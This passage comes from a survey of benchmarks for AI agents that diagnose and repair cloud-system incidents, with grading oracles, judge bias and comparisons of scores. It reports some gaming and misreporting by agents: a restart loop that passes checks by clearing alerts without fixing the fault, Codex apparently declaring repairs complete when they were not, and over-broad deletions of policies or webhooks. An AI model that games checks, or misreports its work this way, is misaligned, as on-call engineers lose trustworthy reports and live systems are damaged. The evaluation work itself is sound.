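Clark and colleagues take the close agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi as a sign that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist and not on which model applies it. The table only partly supports this. Verdicts are either pass or fail, so two models that both disagree with the expert must agree with each other. The table's figures imply that all 12 of Kimi's disagreements with the expert are among GPT-5.4's 15, so the two models agree so closely partly because they disagree with the expert on the same diagnoses. All three models disagreed with the expert on four diagnoses, though the expert may have been wrong.

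Replacing Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as the judge would have changed 12 of the 100 verdicts. Some of those changes might cancel out in an agent's score, but a gap of two or three points between agents could easily depend on the choice of judge.

Sonnet 4.6 also powers Claude Code and one version of Stratus in the same experiments, so as a judge it may favour reasoning that resembles its own. The checklist limits this because its items cover facts, such as a port number, rather than how convincing the explanation is. Sonnet's judgements were also closer to the expert's than those of either outside model, which would be surprising if it were strongly biased.

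But the agreement figures pool all the agents, so they could hide a bias towards some of them. If Sonnet-powered agents wrote half the sample and all five disagreements were undeserved passes for them, their pass rate in the sample would be ten points too high. That case is extreme, but the error would be larger than Claude Code's 2.6-point lead over Codex in diagnosis without noise, so the lead is weak evidence that Claude Code diagnoses better.

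Two other results count against strong favouritism. The Sonnet version of Stratus scored well below Codex in diagnosis, even with Sonnet as the judge. Both Sonnet-powered agents also beat Codex by more than ten points in noise-free mitigation, which ordinary programs check without a model. A better test would be to have GPT-5.4 and Kimi judge every run and see whether the ranking changed.

### One answer, several grades

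Suppose an agent investigating the blocked frontend correctly reports the policy `frontend-block-all-ports` as a cause, but also wrongly reports a fault in the cart program, which looks suspicious only because hardly any requests reach it. If the answer key contains only the policy, the oracles would grade the answer as follows.

| Oracle | Grade |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab's exact match | 0, though a top-3 score would give 1 |
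| ITBench's exact match | 0, since the answer differs from the key |
| ITBench's NTAM | Between 0 and 1, with a penalty for the extra component |
| ITBench-AA's recall-gated precision | 1/2 |
| SREGym's checklist | 8/9 or 7/9 (pass), or 6/9 (fail) |

SREGym's grade depends on how the diagnosis and the key describe the cart. If the agent mentions the cart as a minor contributor, it loses question 7 and scores 8/9. If it presents the cart as a second origin of the incident, it also loses question 3 and scores 7/9, which is still a pass. If the key lists the cart among the components that failed as a consequence, the judge could also answer no to question 2, and the diagnosis would then fail.

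An agent that wrongly includes the cart in its diagnosis may go on to change it. ITBench-AA penalises this mistake heavily, but its agents cannot act on their diagnoses. SREGym's agents can, yet a diagnosis with the same mistake may pass.

### Have the alerts cleared?

An oracle can judge a remediation by checking the system itself. The simplest check, which Jha and colleagues use for ITBench, is whether the alerts that began the incident have stopped. This resembles what an on-call engineer sees, and it works for any fault without a new test for each.

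However, alerts can miss failures. In *SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark with 44 alert rules across its applications, a condition must hold for a set time before the alert fires. This delay prevents false alarms, but it also lets short failures go undetected. If a rule required two minutes of errors, a program that failed for one minute in every five would never trigger it. An alert can also stop firing because the thing it measures has disappeared. If an agent shut down every copy of the frontend, there would be no frontend left to record failed requests.

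Clark and colleagues report that a loop that repeatedly restarts pods, without any diagnosis, passes 8 of 18 ITBench mitigation problems (44%) by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. This is about four times GPT-4o's mitigation rate on ITBench's SRE scenarios, but the two sets of problems differ, so the rates are not directly comparable. Passing a problem that can be passed by restarting pods is poor evidence that an agent understood the incident.

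Some of the eight passes may still have been useful, because restarting can be a legitimate mitigation. A program that slowly leaks memory may run well for hours after a restart, and many engineers would restart it if paged at night. But ITBench's check cannot distinguish this case from one where the restarts only interrupt the measurement while customers continue to see errors.

### Do requests succeed, and is the fault gone?

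A more direct check is to send requests as a customer would and count how many succeed. SREGym's mitigation oracle includes this check, so an agent that silenced an alert by shutting down the frontend would fail. But the check can miss faults in parts of the system that customers don't use. In SREGym's problem with two simultaneous faults, it would pass even if the monitoring program still could not start.

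Clark and colleagues therefore also inspect the application's processes and the Kubernetes cluster, and they write a separate oracle for each problem. A remediation passes only if the fault is resolved and the system is healthy. Restarting a program that has the wrong port number should fail even if no alerts are firing, because the port is still wrong. Checking the state of the live system also makes it harder for an agent to pass by tampering with the test apparatus.

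When an oracle checks the fault itself, it is hard to decide what counts as resolved. In the blocked-frontend example, an oracle could check that the policy `frontend-block-all-ports` no longer exists. But it would fail an agent that kept the policy and added another one allowing the traffic the frontend needs, although that repair works and may be better. An oracle that tests connections to and from the frontend would accept both repairs. However, it would also accept an agent that deleted every policy in the namespace, even if combined with checks on alerts and requests.

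*AIOpsLab* checks the general state of the whole system after mitigation, not just the component where the researchers injected the fault. This can catch a repair that crashes another program. What else it can catch depends on what the check counts as healthy. For example, a program that has lost its network protection still runs normally, so a check that only tests whether programs are running would miss the problem.

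If the agent repairs source code, researchers can check the repair by replaying the failure. Dhatri C and Yashwanth's *Executable Ground Truth* presents TraceRoot, a benchmark in which an agent reads logs and edits the faulty file. An automated test then repeats the steps that caused the failure, and the patch passes if the failure no longer occurs. No model judges the result. Three models with reasoning enabled repaired all five incidents, while three without it repaired one each, mostly because they never finished. Dhatri C and Yashwanth point out that a benchmark that grades only written reports would not reveal this kind of failure. However, five incidents are too few to rank good models, and a replay tests only the failure it was written to reproduce.

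### How long must a recovery last?

An agent may declare success when alerts have cleared only temporarily. Jha and colleagues note that this sometimes happens in live systems because measurements fluctuate, so they gave their agent a tool for waiting and checking again, but the agent decides whether to use it. In SREGym, the oracle itself keeps monitoring the system, which is necessary for failures like the retry storm.

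The right observation period depends on the fault. Suppose a program leaks memory and runs out after an hour. Restarting it frees the memory, so an oracle that monitors the program for five minutes will pass it. To distinguish a restart from a repair, the oracle must monitor the program for more than an hour or check for the leak directly. Longer observation makes every test slower and more expensive, which is a good reason to check for the fault as well as its symptoms.

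Measures of speed, however, penalize agents for taking the time to confirm a recovery. They can also make weak agents look better than they are. In ITBench's results, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has the shortest average repair time even though it mitigated only 2% of the scenarios, because the average covers only successful runs. Clark and colleagues avoid this by counting each run that reaches the 30-minute limit as 30 minutes.

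## How accurately do agents diagnose incidents?

The best diagnosis scores from 2026 range from about 25% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the benchmarks define a correct answer, and some comes from the harness. The agents in these tests only investigate incidents and don't try to fix them.

### OpenRCA and its successor

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. The agent has to work out when a failure began, which component caused it and why. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model in the original experiments solved about 11% of the cases, even with a harness specialised for the task.

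Later models do much better, but accuracy also depends heavily on the harness. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on cases from all three OpenRCA systems and measured how often its first answer was correct.

| Harness around GPT-5.5 | Telecom | Bank | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent, specialised for diagnosis | 36.4% | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 54.5% | 57.1% | 23.2% |
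| OpsHarness, the researchers' own | 72.7% | 64.2% | 37.1% |

OpsHarness adapts as it gains experience. Without this adaptation, it scored 54.5%, 46.4% and 26.8%, about the same as Codex, so most of its advantage comes from adapting. The Telecom percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a test set of only 11 cases. These results are imprecise because one more correct answer would add nine points.

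Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that some of the benchmark's labelled causes are ambiguous, so an agent can pick the labelled answer without establishing what caused the failure. Traversal sells an AI system for incident response, so it has an interest in how people test such systems, but the objection is reasonable. If several answers fit the evidence, a harness that learns from earlier cases may partly be learning which answer the labellers tend to prefer.

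*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 500-case successor to OpenRCA. Fang and colleagues start from faults that researchers injected on purpose, so the cause is known, and trace the effects forward to the symptom that users would notice. Eleven leading models found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases on average. The average rose to 76.0% when any answer with at least one correct service was accepted, so the models usually identified a service that was at fault but missed other causes or added wrong ones.

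### The current ITBench-AA scores

ITBench-AA's recall-gated precision lies between these two extremes, because an answer must include every true cause but extra causes only lower its score. The 59 tasks include exhausted resource quotas and connection pools, failed software releases, and broken network links. Artificial Analysis and IBM run every model in the same harness, with up to 100 turns per task.

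| Model | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 56.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | November 2026 | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | November 2026 | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 (launch) | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 (launch) | 46% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | May 2026 (launch) | 42% |
| GLM-5.1 | May 2026 (launch) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 (launch) | 30% |

The best score rose by about nine points in six months. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.6-point lead over Step 5 Preview is negligible, since it equals about one perfect answer in each model's 177 runs. Of the 59 tasks, 40 are public and 19 are held back. Developers could have trained newer models on the public tasks, deliberately or not, and readers could not tell from the combined score.

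Longer investigations did not produce better answers at launch. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 16 points lower. Cost was also a poor predictor of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per task, while Gemma 4 31B, a small model with downloadable weights, scored 37% at $0.14 per task. In November, GPT-6 Astra had the shortest investigations, at 12.9 turns, but it is not among the top three in Artificial Analysis' results even though it is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

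### When the report is vague

ITBench-AA agents start with alerts, but on-call engineers sometimes start with less. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, varies how much information the agent gets at the start. Some of the 1,079 tasks name the failing service, while others say only that "users are reporting site issues". The tasks also vary in how long the failure went unnoticed and how many faults overlap. Some control tasks have no fault, so the agent should report that nothing is wrong.

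The incidents took place in an online shop of 19 microservices that ran for six days and produced more than 50 GB of telemetry. Agents search the telemetry with the same monitoring tools that engineers use and can read the shop's source code, but they cannot change the shop. As Wang and colleagues point out, the agents query a fixed record, although Gong and colleagues call the environment live.

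Gong and colleagues tested five leading models. At medium difficulty, the best one identified every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which begin with the vaguest reports, the best score was 10%. Taking away the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points for every model. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations, which could lead an engineer to inspect or restart a healthy program.

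Traversal, which built ORCA-bench with researchers from Columbia University and Cornell Tech, argues in its summary that agents would probably do even worse in real companies. The size and constant change of real systems support this view. But Traversal also lists the agents' lack of historical and organisational knowledge as one of the test's simplifications, although it makes the test harder. A company could give its agent old incident reports and notes about its systems, which might raise accuracy.

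### Models and people reading the same graphs

Almost none of these benchmarks has a human score for comparison. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a narrower skill, reading graphs of metrics. Its 750 multiple-choice questions are based on 142 sets of metrics from 63 real incidents at Datadog, a monitoring company. The easiest questions ask whether a graph contains an anomaly. Harder ones ask when it began or how large it was, and the hardest ask whether anomalies in two sets of metrics are related and which came first. A model drafted most of the answer choices from the engineers' chat messages during the incidents, and the researchers checked the questions by hand.

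GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 24.5%, and always choosing the most common type of answer would score 45.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 61.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.8%. An experimental model that Datadog trained for this kind of question reached 63.9%. Two Datadog researchers with expertise in monitoring averaged 72.7%, about nine points above the best model.

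The humans answered only a sample of 188 questions, and on that sample the experts' lead over GPT-5 shrinks to less than four points. GPT-5 missed 58 of those questions, scoring 69.1%, and two colleagues without that expertise scored 69.7%. The study tested too few people to establish that experts read these graphs better than GPT-5, and developers have since released stronger models.

Xie and colleagues also found that people and models make different mistakes. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts missed. Xie and colleagues calculate that one expert and one model would together reach 87.2% if a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either had it, and they call this a "superhuman frontier". However, a second expert would have helped about as much as the model. At least one of the two experts was right on 165 of the 188 questions, so two experts with the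 same perfect judge would reach 87.8%.

### Evidence closure

Wang and colleagues designed Cloud-OpsBench to detect when a correct answer was a guess, by recording which facts the agent had looked up before it answered. They ran eleven models in a simple harness with a limit of 20 steps. The agent has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of permitted labels. On Online Boutique, an online shop made of 11 microservices, the models averaged 59% correct, and GLM-5.1 did best with 78%. On Train Ticket, they averaged 49%, and GPT-5 did best with 68%.

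Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fault. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard faults slow programs down or disrupt their network traffic while every pod appears healthy, so there is no error message to find.

For each case, annotators wrote down the facts that would establish the diagnosis, which Wang and colleagues call milestones. In one Online Boutique case, the currency program receives no traffic. Kubernetes uses an object called a Service to send requests to pods with matching labels, and this Service requires a label, `env=production`, that the currency pods do not have. The milestones are:

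- M₁: the Service has no pods to send requests to;
- M₂: the Service requires `env=production`;
- M₃: the pods lack that label;
- M₄: the application's configuration file shows both the requirement and the pods' labels.

An investigation achieves evidence closure if it satisfies

M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

An agent can establish a milestone with any tool that reveals the fact, and extra queries do not count against it. An agent that sees the empty Service and its required labels, but never checks the pods, has established M₁ and M₂. Wang and colleagues give partial credit by averaging the scores for facts that are all required and taking the highest score among alternatives, so this agent scores [1 + ½] / 2 = 0.75 but has not achieved closure.

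GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis without closure, meaning without complete evidence, in 33.1% of all Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of all Train Ticket cases. It was right in about 68% of cases on each application, so nearly half of its correct answers on Online Boutique and over 40% of those on Train Ticket lacked complete evidence. GPT-5 rarely gave a wrong answer after retrieving complete evidence, but Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so in about a fifth of cases.

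These figures would mean little if the annotators had missed valid routes to the answer, so Wang and colleagues audited 100 correct investigations without closure from three models. In five, the agent had established the cause by a sound route missing from the annotations. In 73, it had found a revealing log line or event but stopped without checking the setting or component behind it. In the other 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault and the agent guessed.

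Closure can still be a strict standard. In one case, the agent saw that a Service selecting pods with the label `app=shipping_service` had none. It correctly reported a label mismatch without checking the pods, which were labelled `shippingservice`. An experienced engineer might make the same inference. In a more worrying case, an agent saw a product catalogue's slowest responses go from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but an overloaded processor or a slow network could also raise response times. The agent's list of permitted answers included "artificial delay", a hint that an engineer would not have.

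The harness affects closure even more than it affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in both the simple harness and Codex, this time allowing up to 50 tool calls.

| Application | Harness | Correct | Evidence closure | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | Simple | 81% | 68% | 55,000 |
| | Codex | 86% | 83% | 126,000 |
| Train Ticket | Simple | 55% | 38% | 129,000 |
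| | Codex | 67% | 81% | 205,000 |

On Train Ticket, Codex more than doubled the rate of closure but raised accuracy by only 12 points. OpenCode, another coding harness, used far more tokens than Codex there and did worse on both measures, so using more tokens does not guarantee a better investigation.

Giving agents records of past investigations helped less consistently. When Wang and colleagues gave three models records of successful investigations with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on Online Boutique but fell from 58% to 56% on Train Ticket. They suggest that a past incident with the same symptoms may have had a different cause, in which case its record leads the agent to run the wrong checks.

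### Can agents explain how the failure spread?

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 investigations of faults in Train Ticket. They ran 500 cases through nine agent frameworks with the model Qwen3.5-Plus, then reran one framework with Claude Sonnet 4.6. To be correct, an agent only had to name a service where the fault began.

Agents appear to do well by this measure. Claude Code with Qwen3.5-Plus found the faulty service in 79.6% of cases, and ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, found it in 79.2%. The five frameworks designed specifically for diagnosis found it in only 42.6% to 53.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the frameworks' fixed procedures and restricted access to data, which prevent them from following up what they find. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai raised its score to 90.0%. The stronger model was also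 more accurate when the fault was far from the symptom. With Qwen3.5-Plus, ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault was two steps away to 57.1% when it was five, whereas with Sonnet it stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%.

At the end of each run, the agent also had to draw a map of how the failure had spread from service to service. Lu and colleagues compared its links with those in a map that they had built from the telemetry and checked by hand:

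Edge F1 = 2 × (links in both maps) / (links in the agent's map + links in the true map)

A perfect map of how the failure spread scores 1. Even among runs that named the right service, no framework averaged more than 0.67. Sonnet, the stronger model, found the source more often, but its map scores were about the same. An incomplete map is weaker evidence of poor investigation than a lack of closure, because an engineer can often repair a fault without knowing every link.

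Fang and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0. Models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%, which leaves about a fifth of the partly correct answers unsupported. Seven of the eight people who wrote *Beyond Fault Localization* also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, so the two studies are not independent. Wang and colleagues are a separate group, however, and their result is consistent with theirs. Programming agents have the problem too. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the code repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work.

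### Rewarding evidence in a competition

Two public competitions in 2025 tried to reward sound investigation directly. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, describe the datasets behind them. AIOps2025 has 400 cases and attracted 561 teams, and RCA100 has 103 cases and attracted 5,532, for a total of 6,093 teams. RCA100 includes a chain of effects for each fault and a list of evidence that the agent should find along the way. AIOps2025 uses this formula:

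score = 100 × (0.4L + 0.4T + 0.1E + 0.1C)

L is the share of cases in which the agent named the right component, T measures whether it described the right type of fault, E is the share of expected evidence that appears in its account, and C rewards short accounts. C is 1 if the accounts that named the right component average five steps or fewer, and e^(−(n−5)/5) if they average n steps, where n is more than five.

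The scoring weights give teams little reason to gather more evidence. A team could score 90 with correct answers and no evidence. A team whose agent went from five steps to ten would lose about 6.3 points for length and would have to cover another 63% of the expected evidence to recover them. Cai and colleagues penalise length to stop agents from padding their accounts with every metric they can name, which is a risk because the evidence score is based on matching keywords. But the penalty also applies to agents that make a few more useful checks.

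Lu and colleagues later tested agents on both datasets. On AIOps2025, ThinkDepth.ai with the Doubao model named the right component in 43.5% of cases. Accuracy rose to 52.5% after they added DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that make the agent survey the available data first and check its reasoning before answering. DiagGuard improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points across all 14 combinations of dataset, framework and model that they tried. This is evidence that careless investigation causes some of the wrong answers.

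### Recurring errors

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 reasoning failures from tests of six models, and *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park, Yun and Lee, 2026) sorts the failures in 1,675 OpenRCA runs into 12 types. The categories differ between studies, but three errors matter most for anyone who might act on an agent's diagnosis.

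Agents in SREGym's noisy tests stopped at the first plausible anomaly, as did most of those in Wang and colleagues' audit. Sebin, Jha and colleagues found the same problem in ITBench (*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, 2026). They labelled each of 310 runs by three models with any of 14 failure patterns it showed. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three, often noticed the right signals and then declared success without checking them. Faulty checking was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

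The weaker models showed more failure patterns per failed run, averaging 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. In 92% of its failed runs, Kimi K2 at some point described a sensible next step and then did something else. It sometimes abandoned the incident to debug its own scripts. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the earlier conversation in 24% of runs, and could lose track of which alerts it was investigating.

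An agent needs a check that could prove its current theory wrong, not just an instruction to keep going. In Lu and colleagues' study, failed runs were longer than successful ones by up to 11.4 rounds of queries. Harder cases probably take longer anyway, so the extra length may not have caused the failures. But the extra rounds often went to repeated queries or unrelated services. Some repetition is harmless, though, and Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs.

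Agents can mistake a trigger or a symptom for the cause. In SREGym's retry storm, a burst of work is the trigger, but the fault is the bad retry setting. ITBench-AA agents that blame the fault-injection software make a related mistake.

Agents often mistake symptoms for causes. When Train Ticket's shared database fails, the programs that use it fill their logs with errors, and agents sometimes blame one of those programs. Lu and colleagues studied 154 failed runs by ThinkDepth.ai and found that the agent had misinterpreted telemetry in 86% of the failures with Sonnet and 61.5% of those with Qwen3.5-Plus, for example by confusing the program that made a call with the one that received it. It had trusted the most prominent anomaly in 42% of the Sonnet failures and 32.7% of the Qwen3.5-Plus failures. DiagGuard reduced many kinds of error but did not significantly reduce misinterpretation, probably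 because it helps agents gather evidence more than it helps them understand it.

An unsure agent can list every cause it suspects, and some scoring rules don't penalize this. Sebin and colleagues, for instance, measured recall alone, because their agents could name only three to five causes and engineers preferred that measure. A short list helps an engineer who will investigate each cause, but it is much less suitable for an agent that will repair everything on it.

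### Which scores can be compared?

| Test | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Exact set of causes | 20.7% (average of 11 models) |
| ORCA-bench, medium difficulty | Every root cause | 25.3% (best model) |
| ITBench-AA | Every cause, with a penalty for extra ones | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ARFBench | Multiple-choice questions about graphs | 63.9% (Datadog's model) |
| ITBench runs by Sebin and colleagues | Share of true causes in a short list | 75.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
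| Cloud-OpsBench, Online Boutique | Component and fault type, from lists | 78% (GLM-5.1) |
| Lu and colleagues' Train Ticket cases | A service where the fault began | 90.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The scores in this table can't be used to rank models. The two OpenRCA 2.0 averages, 20.7% and 76.0%, differ only in how Fang and colleagues counted the answers, and that gap is larger than most of the gaps between benchmarks. ITBench-AA and the runs that Sebin and colleagues examined both derive from ITBench, but Gemini 3 Flash's 75.5% does not show that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because recall does not penalize extra causes. Neither model's score is comparable to the 11.4% of SRE scenarios that Jha and colleagues reported as resolved in 2025, because that figure measures repairs. The 11% from OpenRCA's first experiments is close to 11.4% only by coincidence.

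Scores are safer to compare within one benchmark, with the same cases, scoring and harness. The rise from 47% to 56.2% on ITBench-AA is therefore decent evidence of progress, although models may have seen the public tasks. When the harness changes too, differences in scores reflect both the model and the harness. For example, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.8% in RCA-Agent and 66.0% in OpsHarness across the three OpenRCA systems and three other datasets.

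### Acting on an unsupported diagnosis

An engineer who receives a diagnosis during a real incident can't tell a lucky guess from a wrong one until someone tries the repair, so the main thing they can check beforehand is the evidence. Wang and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of how much that evidence reveals about whether the diagnosis is correct.

| Model and application | Correct when evidence was complete | Correct when it was not |
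|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Online Boutique | about 90% | about 54% |
| GPT-5, Train Ticket | about 96% | about 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, Online Boutique | about 60% | about 20% |

Part of this difference must come from easy cases, where the evidence and the answer are both easier to find. Even so, a reviewer who accepted only fully supported diagnoses from GPT-5 would rarely approve a wrong one, but would send about 60% of cases back for more work. Complete evidence would be a much weaker reason to approve a diagnosis from Qwen3-14B. In practice, the reviewer would have to judge completeness without the annotators' milestones.

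A correct diagnosis can also lack the detail needed for a safe repair. In one Train Ticket case, the login service was trying to reach the database on port 34001, and the database refused the connection. The agent correctly reported an invalid port but never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. The safe repair is to change the login service's setting to 3306. An agent that knows only that the two ports differ could instead move the database to 34001, which would restore the login service but disconnect every program that had been reaching the database on 3306.

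## Do agents that find the cause also fix it?

Agents usually fix an incident once they find its cause, but they fail often enough that a diagnosis score cannot replace a test of repair. They also fix many incidents after naming the wrong cause. The most detailed evidence comes from SREGym, where an agent submits a diagnosis and then repairs the same running system. Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model three times on each of the 90 problems, both with and without noise, for a total of 270 runs per combination in each condition.

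| Agent and model | Noise | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |
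| | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

In tests without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the most systems, even though its diagnosis rate was 11 percentage points below Claude Code's. Clark and colleagues attribute this to Stratus undoing failed repairs and trying again. Codex diagnosed almost as many incidents as Claude Code, but its repair rate was 12 percentage points lower.

Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 came within six points of Claude Code's end-to-end rate with about 55% as many tokens, because it filters telemetry before passing it to the model. Codex used the most tokens, nearly two million per run, and scored lower than both.

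### Correct diagnoses without a repair

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs, so it is possible to work out how often each combination of outcomes occurred. These are the 270 runs without noise:

| Agent and model | Found the cause and fixed it | Found the cause only | Fixed it only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 164 | 32 | 40 | 34 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 148 | 18 | 64 | 40 |
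| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 144 | 45 | 28 | 53 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 74 | 35 | 35 | 126 |

In 45 incidents, nearly a quarter of those it diagnosed, Codex found the cause but left the system broken. A passing diagnosis can omit something the repair needs, which may explain some of these failures. For example, an agent whose diagnosis passed without the right port number still has to find it.

Codex also seems to have stopped too early. It failed to repair the system in 98 runs, including those with a wrong diagnosis. A run that reaches the time limit counts as 1,800 seconds, and Codex averaged 376 seconds, so at most 56 of its runs can have reached the limit. At least 42 of its failures therefore ended sooner, presumably because Codex had reported that the repair was complete, which would have misled the on-call engineer in a real company.

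In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that until the past year, agents tended to attempt large code changes when rolling back to an earlier version or adding capacity would have been enough. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and a version of it for incident response.

### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Conditional probabilities separate the repairs that followed a correct diagnosis from those that did not. Let D stand for a correct diagnosis and M for a successful mitigation. P(M | D) is then the share of correctly diagnosed runs in which the agent also fixed the system, and P(M | not D) is the share of the other runs in which it fixed the system anyway. The overall mitigation rate combines them:

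P(M) = P(D) × P(M | D) + P(not D) × P(M | not D)

Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of incidents without noise. It fixed 83.6% of those and 54.1% of the rest, so

P(M) = 0.726 × 0.836 + 0.274 × 0.541 ≈ 0.607 + 0.148 = 0.755

Claude Code succeeded end to end, with a correct diagnosis and a fix, in 60.7% of runs. It fixed the system after a wrong diagnosis in another 14.8%, for a total of 75.5%, so about one in five of its fixes followed a wrong diagnosis. The share of fixes that followed a wrong diagnosis was 16% for Codex, 30% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and 32% for Stratus with Kimi K2.5.

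In all eight rows of the results, agents fixed 68–89% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly and 22–62% of the others. Clark and colleagues conclude that a correct diagnosis helps guide the repair. This is probably true, but the gap of 25 to 46 percentage points in success rates likely exaggerates how much it helps, because some incidents, such as retry storms, are harder both to diagnose and to fix than others, such as a missing setting with a clear error message. A fairer comparison would use repeated runs of the same problem to check whether the agent fixed it more often when its diagnosis was right.

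Claude Code fixed 204 systems without noise and 206 with it, but the number of fixes that followed a wrong diagnosis rose from 40 to 61, or about three in ten of the fixes made with noise. Measuring only whether services recovered would have missed this increase.

Some of these agents were at least partly right about the cause. An agent that identifies the faulty component and the mechanism but misjudges the scope fails SREGym's checklist, yet it may still have enough information to make the repair.

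### How agents fix what they have misdiagnosed

Clark and colleagues describe two ways this happens but do not count how often each occurs. An agent may recognise a symptom and apply a standard action that happens to work, such as restarting a program that has stopped responding. Or it may notice that the failure persists after a repair, form a new theory and try again.

Stock actions fail when a common symptom has an unusual cause. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of SREGym problems. Pods in the social network application kept running out of memory, and the usual response would be to raise their memory limit. The program's configuration already allowed 256 MiB, but a webhook, which can alter new pods as Kubernetes creates them, was cutting the limit to 16 MiB. Raising the configured limit would have done nothing,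 because the webhook would have cut it again.

The same cluster had four other webhook configurations. An agent that suspected webhooks in general could have deleted all five and restarted the pods. This would have stopped the memory errors, but it would also have disabled whatever the other four webhooks did. The blocked-frontend example had a similarly broad fix, and an agent would be most likely to use this one when its diagnosis was vague.

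The evidence for trial and error comes from Stratus. Agents get no feedback in the benchmark on whether their diagnosis was correct, so often the only sign of a mistake is that the failure persists. With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, Stratus averaged 3.82 repair attempts and about 66 read-only queries during repair after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 attempts and 17 queries after a correct one. By the end of a run with a wrong diagnosis, the agent may understand the fault well, but its diagnosis score depends on what it submitted before the repair began.

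Other conditions do not show this pattern. With Kimi K2.5, Stratus averaged about 1.9 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.8 after a correct one, and it fixed only 22% of the incidents it had misdiagnosed. With Sonnet 4.6 and noise, the averages were 1.61 and 1.55. Stratus often ran out of time in those runs, and its success after a wrong diagnosis fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. The drop is consistent with retries having produced many of the fixes after a wrong diagnosis, but success after a correct diagnosis also fell, from 89.2% to 77.0%.

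Trial and error is more dangerous on a real service than in a benchmark. An agent that succeeds on its fourth attempt has already made three unsuccessful sets of changes to a system that customers are using. SREGym's mitigation rate counts this agent the same as one that made a single correct change.

Once an agent had written down a cause, it tended to read later evidence as support for it during the repair. In one problem, the researchers set an invalid password on the Valkey data store, and a program that depended on it crashed because it could not log in. Agents often blamed the program's low memory limit. They had seen that a basic network connection to Valkey succeeded while the database connection failed, which points to a login problem rather than a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still settled on memory.

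The agent that blamed a nonexistent network delay also failed to fix the problem. Traces showed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, although the receiving program handled requests in microseconds. The agent concluded that the delay must be in the network and proposed repairs there, but it never restarted the affected programs, which was necessary to end the slowdown.

### Thirteen problems of a new kind

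All four combinations did much worse on the 13 SREGym problems that have no counterpart in AIOpsLab or ITBench. These results are from the runs without noise:

| Agent and model | End-to-end success, 34 ported problems | Diagnosis, 13 new problems | Mitigation, 13 new problems | End-to-end success, 13 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
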